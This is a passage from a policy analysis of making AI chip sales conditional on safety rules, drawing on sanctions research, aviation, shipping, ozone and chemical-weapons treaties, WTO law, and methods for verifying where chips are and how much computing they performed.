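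Felbermayr and colleagues add that some governments that would eventually yield will hold out for a while in case the sender is bluffing. Senders therefore have to punish a stubborn target now and then, even when they expect the sanctions to fail, or nobody will believe the next threat. Similarly, if a chip supplier gave way to the first large customer that refused its safety tests, Arvenia would notice and doubt the supplier's next threat.

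Morgan and colleagues left standing laws that threaten everyone out of their data, because otherwise every country that does not sponsor terrorists would count as a success for American sanctions law. That was sensible, but conditional access relies on this kind of threat. Arvenia would know the rule before it ordered any chips, and if the rule worked well, there might be no dispute to record.

### Nuclear programmes that never started

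Miller's 2014 study, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, examined whether the threat of sanctions deters countries from seeking nuclear weapons. In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws that would cut off aid to countries trading in the technology for making bomb material without adequate inspection. Miller argued that these laws made the American threat believable. Using data from 1950 to 2000, he found that states which depended on the United States for trade and security became much less likely to start a weapons programme. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions that Washington did impose usually failed.

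South Korea shows how such a threat can work. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger American financing for a power reactor and the wider alliance, and South Korea dropped the plan. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that sanctions caused South Korea no economic loss.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the South Korean case. Like Miller's later work, it rests on very few weapons programmes, and the new laws came at almost the same time as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries that depended on the United States also tended to have its military protection, which gave them less need for a bomb. A dependent government may also break its promises. According to Pape, Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then carried on.

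Still, Miller's argument is probably the best historical support for conditional access, because it concerns a rule made public in advance and countries that valued what they stood to lose. It also implies that such a rule will have little effect on a government that has already decided to do without American goods.

### Small demands on friendly governments

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 51 per cent of cases when the demand was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and in about 30 per cent otherwise. Success also depended on the countries' relations before the dispute. The table gives their success rates for two kinds of demand and for all cases combined.

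| Demand | Cordial relations | Neutral | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Major policy change, such as surrendering territory | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All cases | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Some of these groups are small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the difference between friends and enemies is large, because a friend usually has more trade and aid to lose and worries less that one concession will lead to more demands.

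Asking Arvenia to test its models before release would probably count as a modest demand, but asking China to halt a frontier programme it considers vital to its security would be a major one. Sanctions have the worst record when they make major demands on hostile governments. Governments also have little experience of sanctioning a target of China's size, since the typical sender in these cases had an economy about 105 times as large as the target's.

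The cost to the target also matters. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, and failed ones 1.6 per cent. But the target weighs this loss against what it would give up by complying, and a government fighting for its survival will put up with a great deal. The target's dependence on trade with the sender was a surprisingly weak guide to success. The sender accounted for an average of 33 per cent of the target's trade in successes and 29 per cent in failures.

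Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions in full at once rather than tighten them gradually. Gradual tightening gives the target time to find other suppliers or start making the goods itself. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a study in which trade sanctions on Iran raised output in some of its farm sectors by up to 30 per cent. The case for speed is easy to overstate, though, because a dispute with a target that gives in easily will end quickly however the sanctions are imposed.

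### Do more senders help?

In Morgan and colleagues' data, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for sanctions by one country. The obvious explanation is that the target has fewer other suppliers to turn to. However, several earlier studies found that countries acting alone did at least as well.

One reason coalitions don't reliably make sanctions more effective may be that governments seek partners mainly when they expect strong resistance, so coalitions take on the hardest cases. Partners may also want different things, or agree only on a penalty mild enough for the most reluctant of them to accept. Hufbauer and colleagues found that governments imposing sanctions seldom sought help with modest demands, but that when the demands were major, cooperation was far more common among the successes than the failures. Working through an international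 institution seems to help more reliably, perhaps because members find it harder to withdraw quietly.

A member that makes no chips or machines adds little to the threat, and one capable outsider willing to sell can weaken it a lot. The 51 per cent is therefore not a reason to sign up as many countries as possible.

### Chips for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted chip sales to Russia. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that almost all scholars expected the wider sanctions to hurt Russia's economy but not make it leave Ukraine. The narrower purpose of the chip controls was to make weapons harder and more expensive to build.

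At first, sanctions seemed not to reduce even Russia's supply of chips. Analysts at the Kyiv School of Economics put Russia's chip imports at about $2.5 billion in 2022, up from $1.8 billion the year before. But spending can rise while supply falls if prices rise enough. Spending rose by 39 per cent, so if prices had risen by half, Russia would have received about 7 per cent fewer chips.

Researchers at the Bank of Finland calculated that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods of all kinds rose by almost 90 per cent for Russian buyers and by about 9 per cent for other buyers.

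The Japanese newspaper Nikkei examined Russian customs records for 2022 and found that about three-quarters of the large shipments of American chips had come from Hong Kong or mainland China. Trade in other goods also shifted towards countries that had not imposed sanctions. In *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24 per cent, relative to its trade with other countries. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary rerouting would explain, which suggests that trading with them had become cheaper. Yalcin and colleagues think these gains might outweigh Russia's losses, though they urge caution about the estimates.

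The controls still made Russia pay more, wait longer and rely on middlemen. Russian processor designers also lost access to TSMC, which had made their most advanced chips, and traders in Hong Kong could not replace its manufacturing. But keeping up the pressure takes constant work because new middlemen appear as fast as officials blacklist old ones. CNAS (2026) found that new American listings against Russia slowed sharply in 2025.

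A missile needs only a handful of cheap chips, which manufacturers also put in cars and washing machines. Arvenia's supply would be harder to reroute because it needs 50,000 of one expensive chip, along with servers, cooling and technical support, although smugglers have moved AI chips too. The loss of TSMC is therefore a better guide than the trade in missile parts to what refusing AI chips would do.

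### Refusing a sale and cutting one off

None of these success rates applies directly to withholding AI chips. In 2023 about 80 per cent of sanctions regimes did not restrict trade and relied on measures such as frozen assets and travel bans. Pape also excludes strategic embargoes, which deny a rival particular goods to hold back its military, because the rival cannot end them by changing its conduct. The American chip ban of October 2022 was largely such an embargo. Conditional access is closer to a sanction, provided the buyer can get the chips by complying.

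Arvenia would probably feel less pressure from being refused chips it has never had than from losing a supply it relied on. People tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Companies and hospitals that used the chips would also complain if an existing supply stopped, but a country that has never had the chips has no such users. A new buyer can also choose Huawei more easily, because it has not yet written any software for Nvidia's chips.

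A condition of purchase is easier to accept than an ultimatum. Pape blames many failures on nationalism, which leads people to endure hardship rather than see their government give in to foreigners. A government that passes a safety test before signing a contract can present it as a business decision. Once the data centres are running, a threat to stop deliveries is much more like an ordinary sanction, because it puts more pressure on the government and makes complying a greater blow to national pride.

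The findings about friendly governments and modest demands probably carry over best, because they depend on how a government weighs a demand against a relationship, regardless of which goods are restricted. Felbermayr and colleagues also report that threats work better when the demand is precise. A supplier could easily tell Arvenia to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations, but would find it much harder to specify what Arvenia must do to make the resulting models safe.

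## What happened when market access was tied to a safety or environmental standard?

Airlines, shipowners and chemical makers can already lose foreign business if they, or the governments that regulate them, fall short of a standard that somebody checks. Governments have mostly met such standards when they had a lot of trade to lose and could comply cheaply. A few governments that wanted to keep chemical weapons stayed out of the treaty banning them and accepted the loss of trade.

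### Grading the regulator

International flying has depended on a safety condition since the 1944 Chicago Convention. Under Article 33, a country must accept another country's pilot licences and aircraft certificates if the issuing country applies at least the minimum international standards. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose auditors check whether each government has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and the power to correct safety problems. ICAO can publish a warning about a country, but it cannot stop that country's airlines from flying.

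Other governments penalize countries that fall short of international aviation safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has graded foreign regulators since 1992 on eight elements that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) considers critical, according to The Bulkhead Seat's *FAA Returns Thailand to Category 1 Aviation Safety Rating*. If a country falls from Category 1 to Category 2, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the US but may not add any or enter new partnerships to sell seats with American airlines.

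Thailand held Category 1 from 1997, according to CAPA (2025), an aviation research firm. In January 2015 ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand's regulator certified airlines, and in June ICAO put a red flag beside the country on its website. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December. Shepardson (2025), in *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods.

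By then the Thai government had replaced its regulator with the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). CAAT hired British advisers and re-examined the airlines that flew abroad. In September 2017 it suspended the international flights of about a dozen airlines that had not yet passed, and ICAO removed the red flag the following month.

Thailand took much longer to regain its American grade. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and identified 36 problems, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The FAA restored Category 1 on 22 April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

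The downgrade probably cost Thailand little in direct trade with the United States. Thai Airways had dropped its loss-making Los Angeles route weeks earlier, and ch-aviation (2025) reports that no airline was flying between the two countries when the rating returned. The wider effects are harder to measure. South Korea and some other countries follow the American rating, according to The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025), and Thai Examiner reports that several Latin American airlines put off plans to serve Bangkok. Even so, the number of foreign visitors rose by about a third between 2015 and 2019. (United Airlines returned to Bangkok in October 2025, which CAAT presented as a sign of renewed confidence, but the downgrade had never barred American airlines.)

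Thailand took about 28 months to clear the ICAO warning, which threatened its flights to nearby Asian countries. Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American routes, recovered from an FAA downgrade in about the same time, between 2021 and 2023. Both governments seem to have moved fastest where they had the most to lose, although the pandemic also delayed Thailand's dealings with the FAA.

The penalty also does little harm to the country that imposes it. American airlines can keep flying to a downgraded country while that country's own airlines cannot expand, so the FAA faces little pressure at home to lift the penalty. By contrast, a supplier that refused to sell chips to Arvenia would lose the sale.

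It is hard to say how much safer all this has made flying. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved enormously in that time, and ICAO's audits became compulsory only in 1999.

Other countries also rarely grade the United States in return. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX with a design flaw that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Many countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, but none of them stopped American airlines from adding flights. A chip scheme run by the leading AI countries would probably also fail to penalize those countries for their own safety failures.

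### Tankers and ports

A shipowner can register a ship in a country with lax inspectors, so ports do their own checks. Since 1982 European port authorities have shared inspection results under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. They detain dangerous ships, inspect ships registered in badly rated countries more often, and ban ships they have detained repeatedly. A careful owner therefore has a reason to register in a country with a good record.

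Inspection worked best once the rules covered things inspectors could check. Early treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. In the 1970s a new treaty, MARPOL, required equipment such as separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector could see in port. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in 1994 that owners often ignored the discharge limits but almost always installed the equipment. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* reports that more than 99 per cent of oil now travels in ships that meet MARPOL's specifications. Each port that demanded the equipment made a tanker without it less useful, which increased the pressure on the remaining owners to install it.

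An AI agreement could likewise require monitoring equipment in data centres, but this equipment would prevent harm less directly than a separate ballast tank does.

### The ozone treaty and its outsiders

Members of the Montreal Protocol must phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and restrict trade with outsiders. Under the text in UNEP's *Article 4*, the restrictions on the first group of chemicals were to arrive in stages:

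- From 1990, members could not import the chemicals from outsiders.
- From 1993, they could not export the chemicals to outsiders.
- By 1992, they had to list products containing the chemicals, and then ban imports of those products from outsiders.
- By 1994, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

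According to Barrett, experts advised that the last of these was unworkable, and members never adopted it. The proposed International AI Organization's import rule would face the same difficulty, because a shoe designed with an untested model looks no different from other shoes.

The treaty has two further provisions that a chip agreement could copy. First, members may trade with an outsider if they find that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to show it. Taiwan, which could not join, protected its exports by following the limits. Second, members must discourage exports to outsiders of technology for making the chemicals, but technology for recycling, destroying or replacing them is exempt. Members of an AI agreement could similarly withhold chips from Arvenia but still send it testing software.

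The treaty began with 46 countries, including the main producers, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit and reports that members never had to carry it out because the threat was enough. As a result, there is little direct evidence of the threat's effect. *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (Morin, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that one statistical study, by Beron and colleagues in 2003, disputes that the ban made joining more attractive.

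Money clearly mattered to the largest developing countries, China and India, which refused to join without financial help. In June 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is better evidence that the trade ban encouraged countries to join, because the restrictions on products threatened its exports of cars and electrical goods.

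Cheap substitutes for CFCs probably mattered more than the ban or the fund. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. Without substitutes, a fund of this size would have covered only a small part of the cost, and many governments might have preferred losing the trade to complying. The substitutes and the fund lowered *c*, the cost of complying in the earlier conditions for joining, while the ban raised *v*, the value of access. AI developers have no comparable replacement for a profitable model that fails its safety tests.

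Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not end cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Air samples revealed the cheating, but only after several years, and air sampling can't detect a secret AI training run.

The Montreal Protocol could be an exception, so Morin and colleagues examined 647 environmental agreements signed between 1945 and 2015. They counted the clauses restricting trade in each agreement and compared that count with the number of countries that joined later. In their basic estimate, each extra clause went with about 15 per cent more new members and 23 per cent more amendments, most of which strengthened the agreement. Clauses that made trade easier had no clear effect.

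Members of an Atlantic tuna treaty restricted imports of tuna caught by ships from non-member countries. Belize, Honduras, Panama and others then reformed their fishing practices and joined the treaty.

The size of the founders' economies explains part of this pattern. When Morin and colleagues controlled for it, the link between trade restrictions and new members shrank by almost two-fifths and became statistically weak. A ban has more force when the countries imposing it buy a lot, as models of climate clubs also predict. The researchers counted members and amendments, so their results don't show whether fish stocks or forests improved.

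### Chemicals that countries could not buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, partly by how much ordinary industry uses them. The more industry uses a chemical, the less the treaty restricts its sale to countries that haven't joined.

| Schedule | Examples | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Banned from the start |
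| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

The threat influenced the debate in the United States. In early 1997 the Senate had still not approved the treaty, and the chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The industry's lobbying was only one of several influences. The government had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons and wanted other countries to do the same.

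The convention now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and the first three have had security reasons that outweigh access to chemicals such as thiodiglycol. Syria also stayed out for sixteen years. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again after it joined. The trade limits could at most make it harder for a government like Syria's to produce weapons.

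In their usefulness to ordinary business, AI chips are closest to the chemicals in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but most proposals would restrict them as tightly as those in Schedule 2. The convention's negotiators did not restrict phosgene that tightly, and placed it in Schedule 3 because industry uses it widely.

### A carbon bill at the border

The European Union has begun to charge for the carbon dioxide released in making certain imports, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. It deducts any carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad. A foreign government can therefore introduce its own carbon price and keep money that would otherwise go to Europe.

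Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and the charge has applied to goods imported since January 2026. But under changes made in 2025, importers can't buy the certificates they need until February 2027. The evidence so far is about how governments reacted before anyone had paid the charge.

Turkey is the clearest case, since it sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU. In July 2025 it passed a climate law that provides for an emissions trading scheme, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute, and officials openly linked the plan to the European charge. Brazil passed a law for a carbon market in December 2024, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025. The charge may have sped up both efforts, but China had been running trial carbon markets since 2013 and Brazil had debated one for years. Russia responded to the charge by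 complaining to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Europe limited the charge to a few bulk materials partly because emissions are hard to trace. Barrett warned in 2008 that two identical products from the same country could have very different carbon footprints, depending on how each factory got its electricity. The charge also covers only what a country sells to Europe, so a steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can export from the clean one and supply its home market from the dirty one, without cutting emissions. An AI developer could do much the same by selling a carefully tested model in Europe and an untested one everywhere else.

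### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in 2022 that asked whether treaties in general achieve what they set out to do. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, and they covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

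*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, a means of enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference on their own. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better, which is encouraging for an agreement among a handful of chip suppliers.

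A steel dispute that Barrett describes shows why trade rules can be easier to enforce than AI safety standards. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The EU was harmed by the breach, so it had a strong reason to retaliate, and it could do so directly. No single country has as strong a reason to act when a developer skips a safety test. The steel dispute also took 21 months, long enough to train and release several models.

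The review's findings are less solid than they sound. To combine studies that measured very different things, the review converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This shows how clearly a treaty had an effect, not how large the effect was. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another cuts it by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15 points. The first scores 4 and the second about 1.3, although the second may have done far more good.

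Selection also complicates these results, as it does those of the nuclear export studies, because countries choose which treaties to join, and some sign only treaties that require what they already planned to do. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this is a real difficulty but argues that a treaty can attract willing countries and still restrain them. Negotiators also choose the penalties, and may accept them only where they expect few breaches. Even the success of trade treaties is less settled than the review suggests, because economists have argued since 2004 about how much WTO membership increases trade.

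Hoffman's result therefore supports adding penalties to inspections, but it does not show that inspections are useless.

### Would conditions on AI trade be lawful?

WTO rules for goods cover products such as chips. A separate WTO agreement covers services, though some of its duties apply only to sectors a country has agreed to open. Three of the rules for goods would restrict conditional access. A member must treat similar products from, or going to, all other members equally. It must not treat imports worse than domestic products. With some exceptions, it may not ban or limit imports or exports. If Arvenia is a WTO member, a supplier that refuses to sell it chips while selling them to Arvenia's neighbour needs an exception.

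One exception allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues expect AI restrictions to qualify. WTO judges would ask how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as important, but it would be harder to prove that refusing to trade with Arvenia reduces the risk, especially while researchers disagree about what a good safety test is. Trager and colleagues think agreed international standards would help, because WTO law gives them particular weight in assessments of technical rules.

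The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against how the United States ran the scheme. They accepted its aim under an exception for conserving natural resources, but objected that the United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country was uncertified. The judges upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept programmes that were different but equally effective.

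By that reasoning, a scheme that certifies only whole countries would be vulnerable if it shut out a careful Arvenian company along with the careless ones. It would be less vulnerable if it let that company qualify separately and accepted Arvenian laws that achieve the same safety by other means.

A supplier would also have to restrain its own developers. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, partly because China had not restricted its own industry comparably. The United States would face the same objection if it refused chips to Arvenia over missing safety tests while leaving such tests voluntary at home. The EU AI Act is less open to this objection because it puts the same duties on European and foreign developers.

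Governments can instead rely on the security exception, which lets a WTO member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether the circumstances a government cites, such as a war or another emergency in international relations, actually exist. The exception may cover restrictions on selling chips to a military rival, but it is a poor fit for restrictions on a friendly country whose developers skipped their safety tests.

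A government that loses such a case can avoid the consequences by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The ruling does not take effect while the appeal is pending. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of later steel tariffs, and it appealed. China's complaint against the American chip controls, brought the same month, has not produced a ruling.

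## Can compliance with AI safety rules be checked?

Inspectors can already confirm that a country's declared chips are where it says they are. Measuring how much computing those chips have done is harder, and finding out what they computed is harder still. Nobody knows how to prove that the resulting model is safe.

Suppose Arvenia has received its 50,000 chips and makes four claims to the suppliers, each of which needs its own evidence. The chips are all in three named buildings. Nobody has used them for an undeclared training run above 10²⁵ operations. Apart from the declared training, they have only served customers. The model from the declared training is safe.

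### Where the chips are

Checking compliance starts with a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and building. The United States does not have one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that US export records add up past shipments but do not show what a site holds today, although data centres that are validated end users must keep inventories and report twice a year.

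Before an inspection, the operator sends in its licence, inventory, rack plan and shipping records. On the day, the inspectors confirm the identity of the staff who meet them, pick serial numbers at random and find the matching chips. They also check that the machines work, because in 2026 American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set out dummy servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors to count.

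Two other methods don't require inspectors to travel. In a video walkthrough, the operator's staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them and sets unexpected tasks, such as holding up a code, to make AI-generated video harder to pass off as live. In a random return, the operator has 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to a nearby American embassy. This would add little to the chip replacement that data centres already do. One American supercomputing centre, for example, replaced about 0.45 per cent of its AI chips a year.

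A ping check estimates the maximum distance between a chip and a server at a known place by timing the chip's reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in ordinary optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a congested network can also cause one. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, and report that a rudimentary version has worked on the H100.

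Location checks that use pings can also fail. A smuggler could use fast private cables to make a chip seem to be somewhere else, or take over one of the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. Chips stored in a warehouse don't respond to pings. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that current schemes only report whether a chip is inside the permitted area, so a regulator or exporter still has to act on the report.

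Nvidia is starting to use location checks more widely and will require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026). *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to Congress that week.

Congress is considering a broader rule, the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require location checks on exported AI chips. The checks could be inspections, company statements or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman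 who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could weaken security. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip built to give the US government access, in which a researcher found a major flaw. Supporters reply in a fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill does not require kill switches or anything else that limits how a chip works. That addresses fears of remote shutdown but leaves open whether a badly designed check would help hackers. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would also accept "periodic" inspections, which give an operator time to prepare.

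### Three hundred serial numbers

Inspectors do not need to examine all 50,000 chips. Suppose 1 per cent of them, or 500, have gone missing. If the inspectors pick one serial number at random, the chance that its chip is still there is 0.99. If they pick 300, the chance that every one of those chips is there is about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. That is far more than the 14 per cent that was enough to deter Arvenia in one of the earlier examples.

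A sample of 300 would work about as well for a million chips with 1 per cent missing, because detection depends mostly on the share missing, not the size of the stock. If only 50 of Arvenia's chips had gone, a sample of 300 would reveal a gap 26 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would have to check about 2,900 chips to get back to 95 per cent. They must also choose which chips to check themselves, at the last moment, and visit all three buildings at once. Otherwise Arvenia could move chips from one building to fill the gaps in another.

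### The data centre that nobody declared

Suppose Arvenia has also bought 10,000 H100s through front companies and put them in a building it never declared. The inspectors pick chips to check from Arvenia's list, and the hidden chips' serial numbers are not on it, so the chance of picking one is zero. The inspectors could check every declared chip, find all 50,000 in place and report full compliance. At the training speed assumed earlier, the hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

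Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly to its reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before investigators are likely to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test on satellite images, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container and could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten months, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

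Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators cannot rule out a hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced, still twenty times as many as Arvenia ordered.

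Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. If every new chip were registered and monitored, a secret data centre could use only older chips, which fall further behind each year. But every chip factory would have to take part, including those that supply Huawei.

An undeclared site also needs people to wire it, cool it and run the training. A whistleblower scheme would let them report specified breaches confidentially to the inspecting body and protect them from dismissal and prosecution. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers both methods relatively simple, but says that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A government that runs the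 secret project itself can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the whistleblower scheme would probably have to offer asylum as well.

### How much computing the chips did

At the same training speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. If Arvenia's 50,000 chips were H100s, they would provide 438 million chip-hours a year, so a single undeclared run would use 1.6 per cent of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the year's chip-hours, including the hours when the chips were supposedly idle.

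Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the European Union, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to confirm the computing totals developers report.

A power meter outside the chips offers some independent evidence, since every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the data and the number format, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this makes possible. Let *D* be the number of declared operations, and let *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ be the most and the least energy that each could have used. Let *r*꜀ be the least energy a covert operation could use, and Δ*E* the uncertainty about energy spent on cooling, idling and other overheads.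 The energy reading cannot exclude up to

[(*r*ₕ − *r*ₗ)*D* + Δ*E*] / *r*꜀

covert operations. In effect, the operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, lets the inspectors suppose that it was expensive, and spends the difference on something else.

The covert work must also fit into the time left over, but a chip can do more operations in that time by using less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If declared 16-bit work takes half the time, covert 8-bit work in the other half can involve as many operations as the chip could have done at 16 bits in the whole period.

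Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out covert work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. They also found a schedule that matched the expected energy while hiding at least 0.41 of that capacity. The worst-case bound fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which included rerunning the declared work. If even that lower bound applied to 50,000 H100s, about 9 × 10²⁵ covert operations could go undetected in a year, nine times the threshold in Arvenia's claim. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and a real operator might not be able to hide so much.

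Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but they were built for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware might interfere with them. A tamper-resistant module like the one Gomes proposes would be more secure. It would attach the chip's identity and the time to each count and sign the result with a key that the owner cannot extract, so that inspectors could verify the signatures and add up the counts.

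### What the chips computed

The current a chip draws varies differently when it is training a model than when it is answering customers' questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 running a small model. A detector learned the current's pattern when the chip was idle or serving the model, and flagged anything else. In a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training instead, and their detection rate fell to as low as 43 per cent when training was disguised in some ways not included in those examples.

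The detector's weak point is that the operator can corrupt the recordings of permitted work used to set its alarm level. In one check, Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of these recordings. The detector then missed all of the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the detector with training they had arranged themselves.

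The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 50,000 chips set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be about 136,000 a day. A true alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might not have been training.

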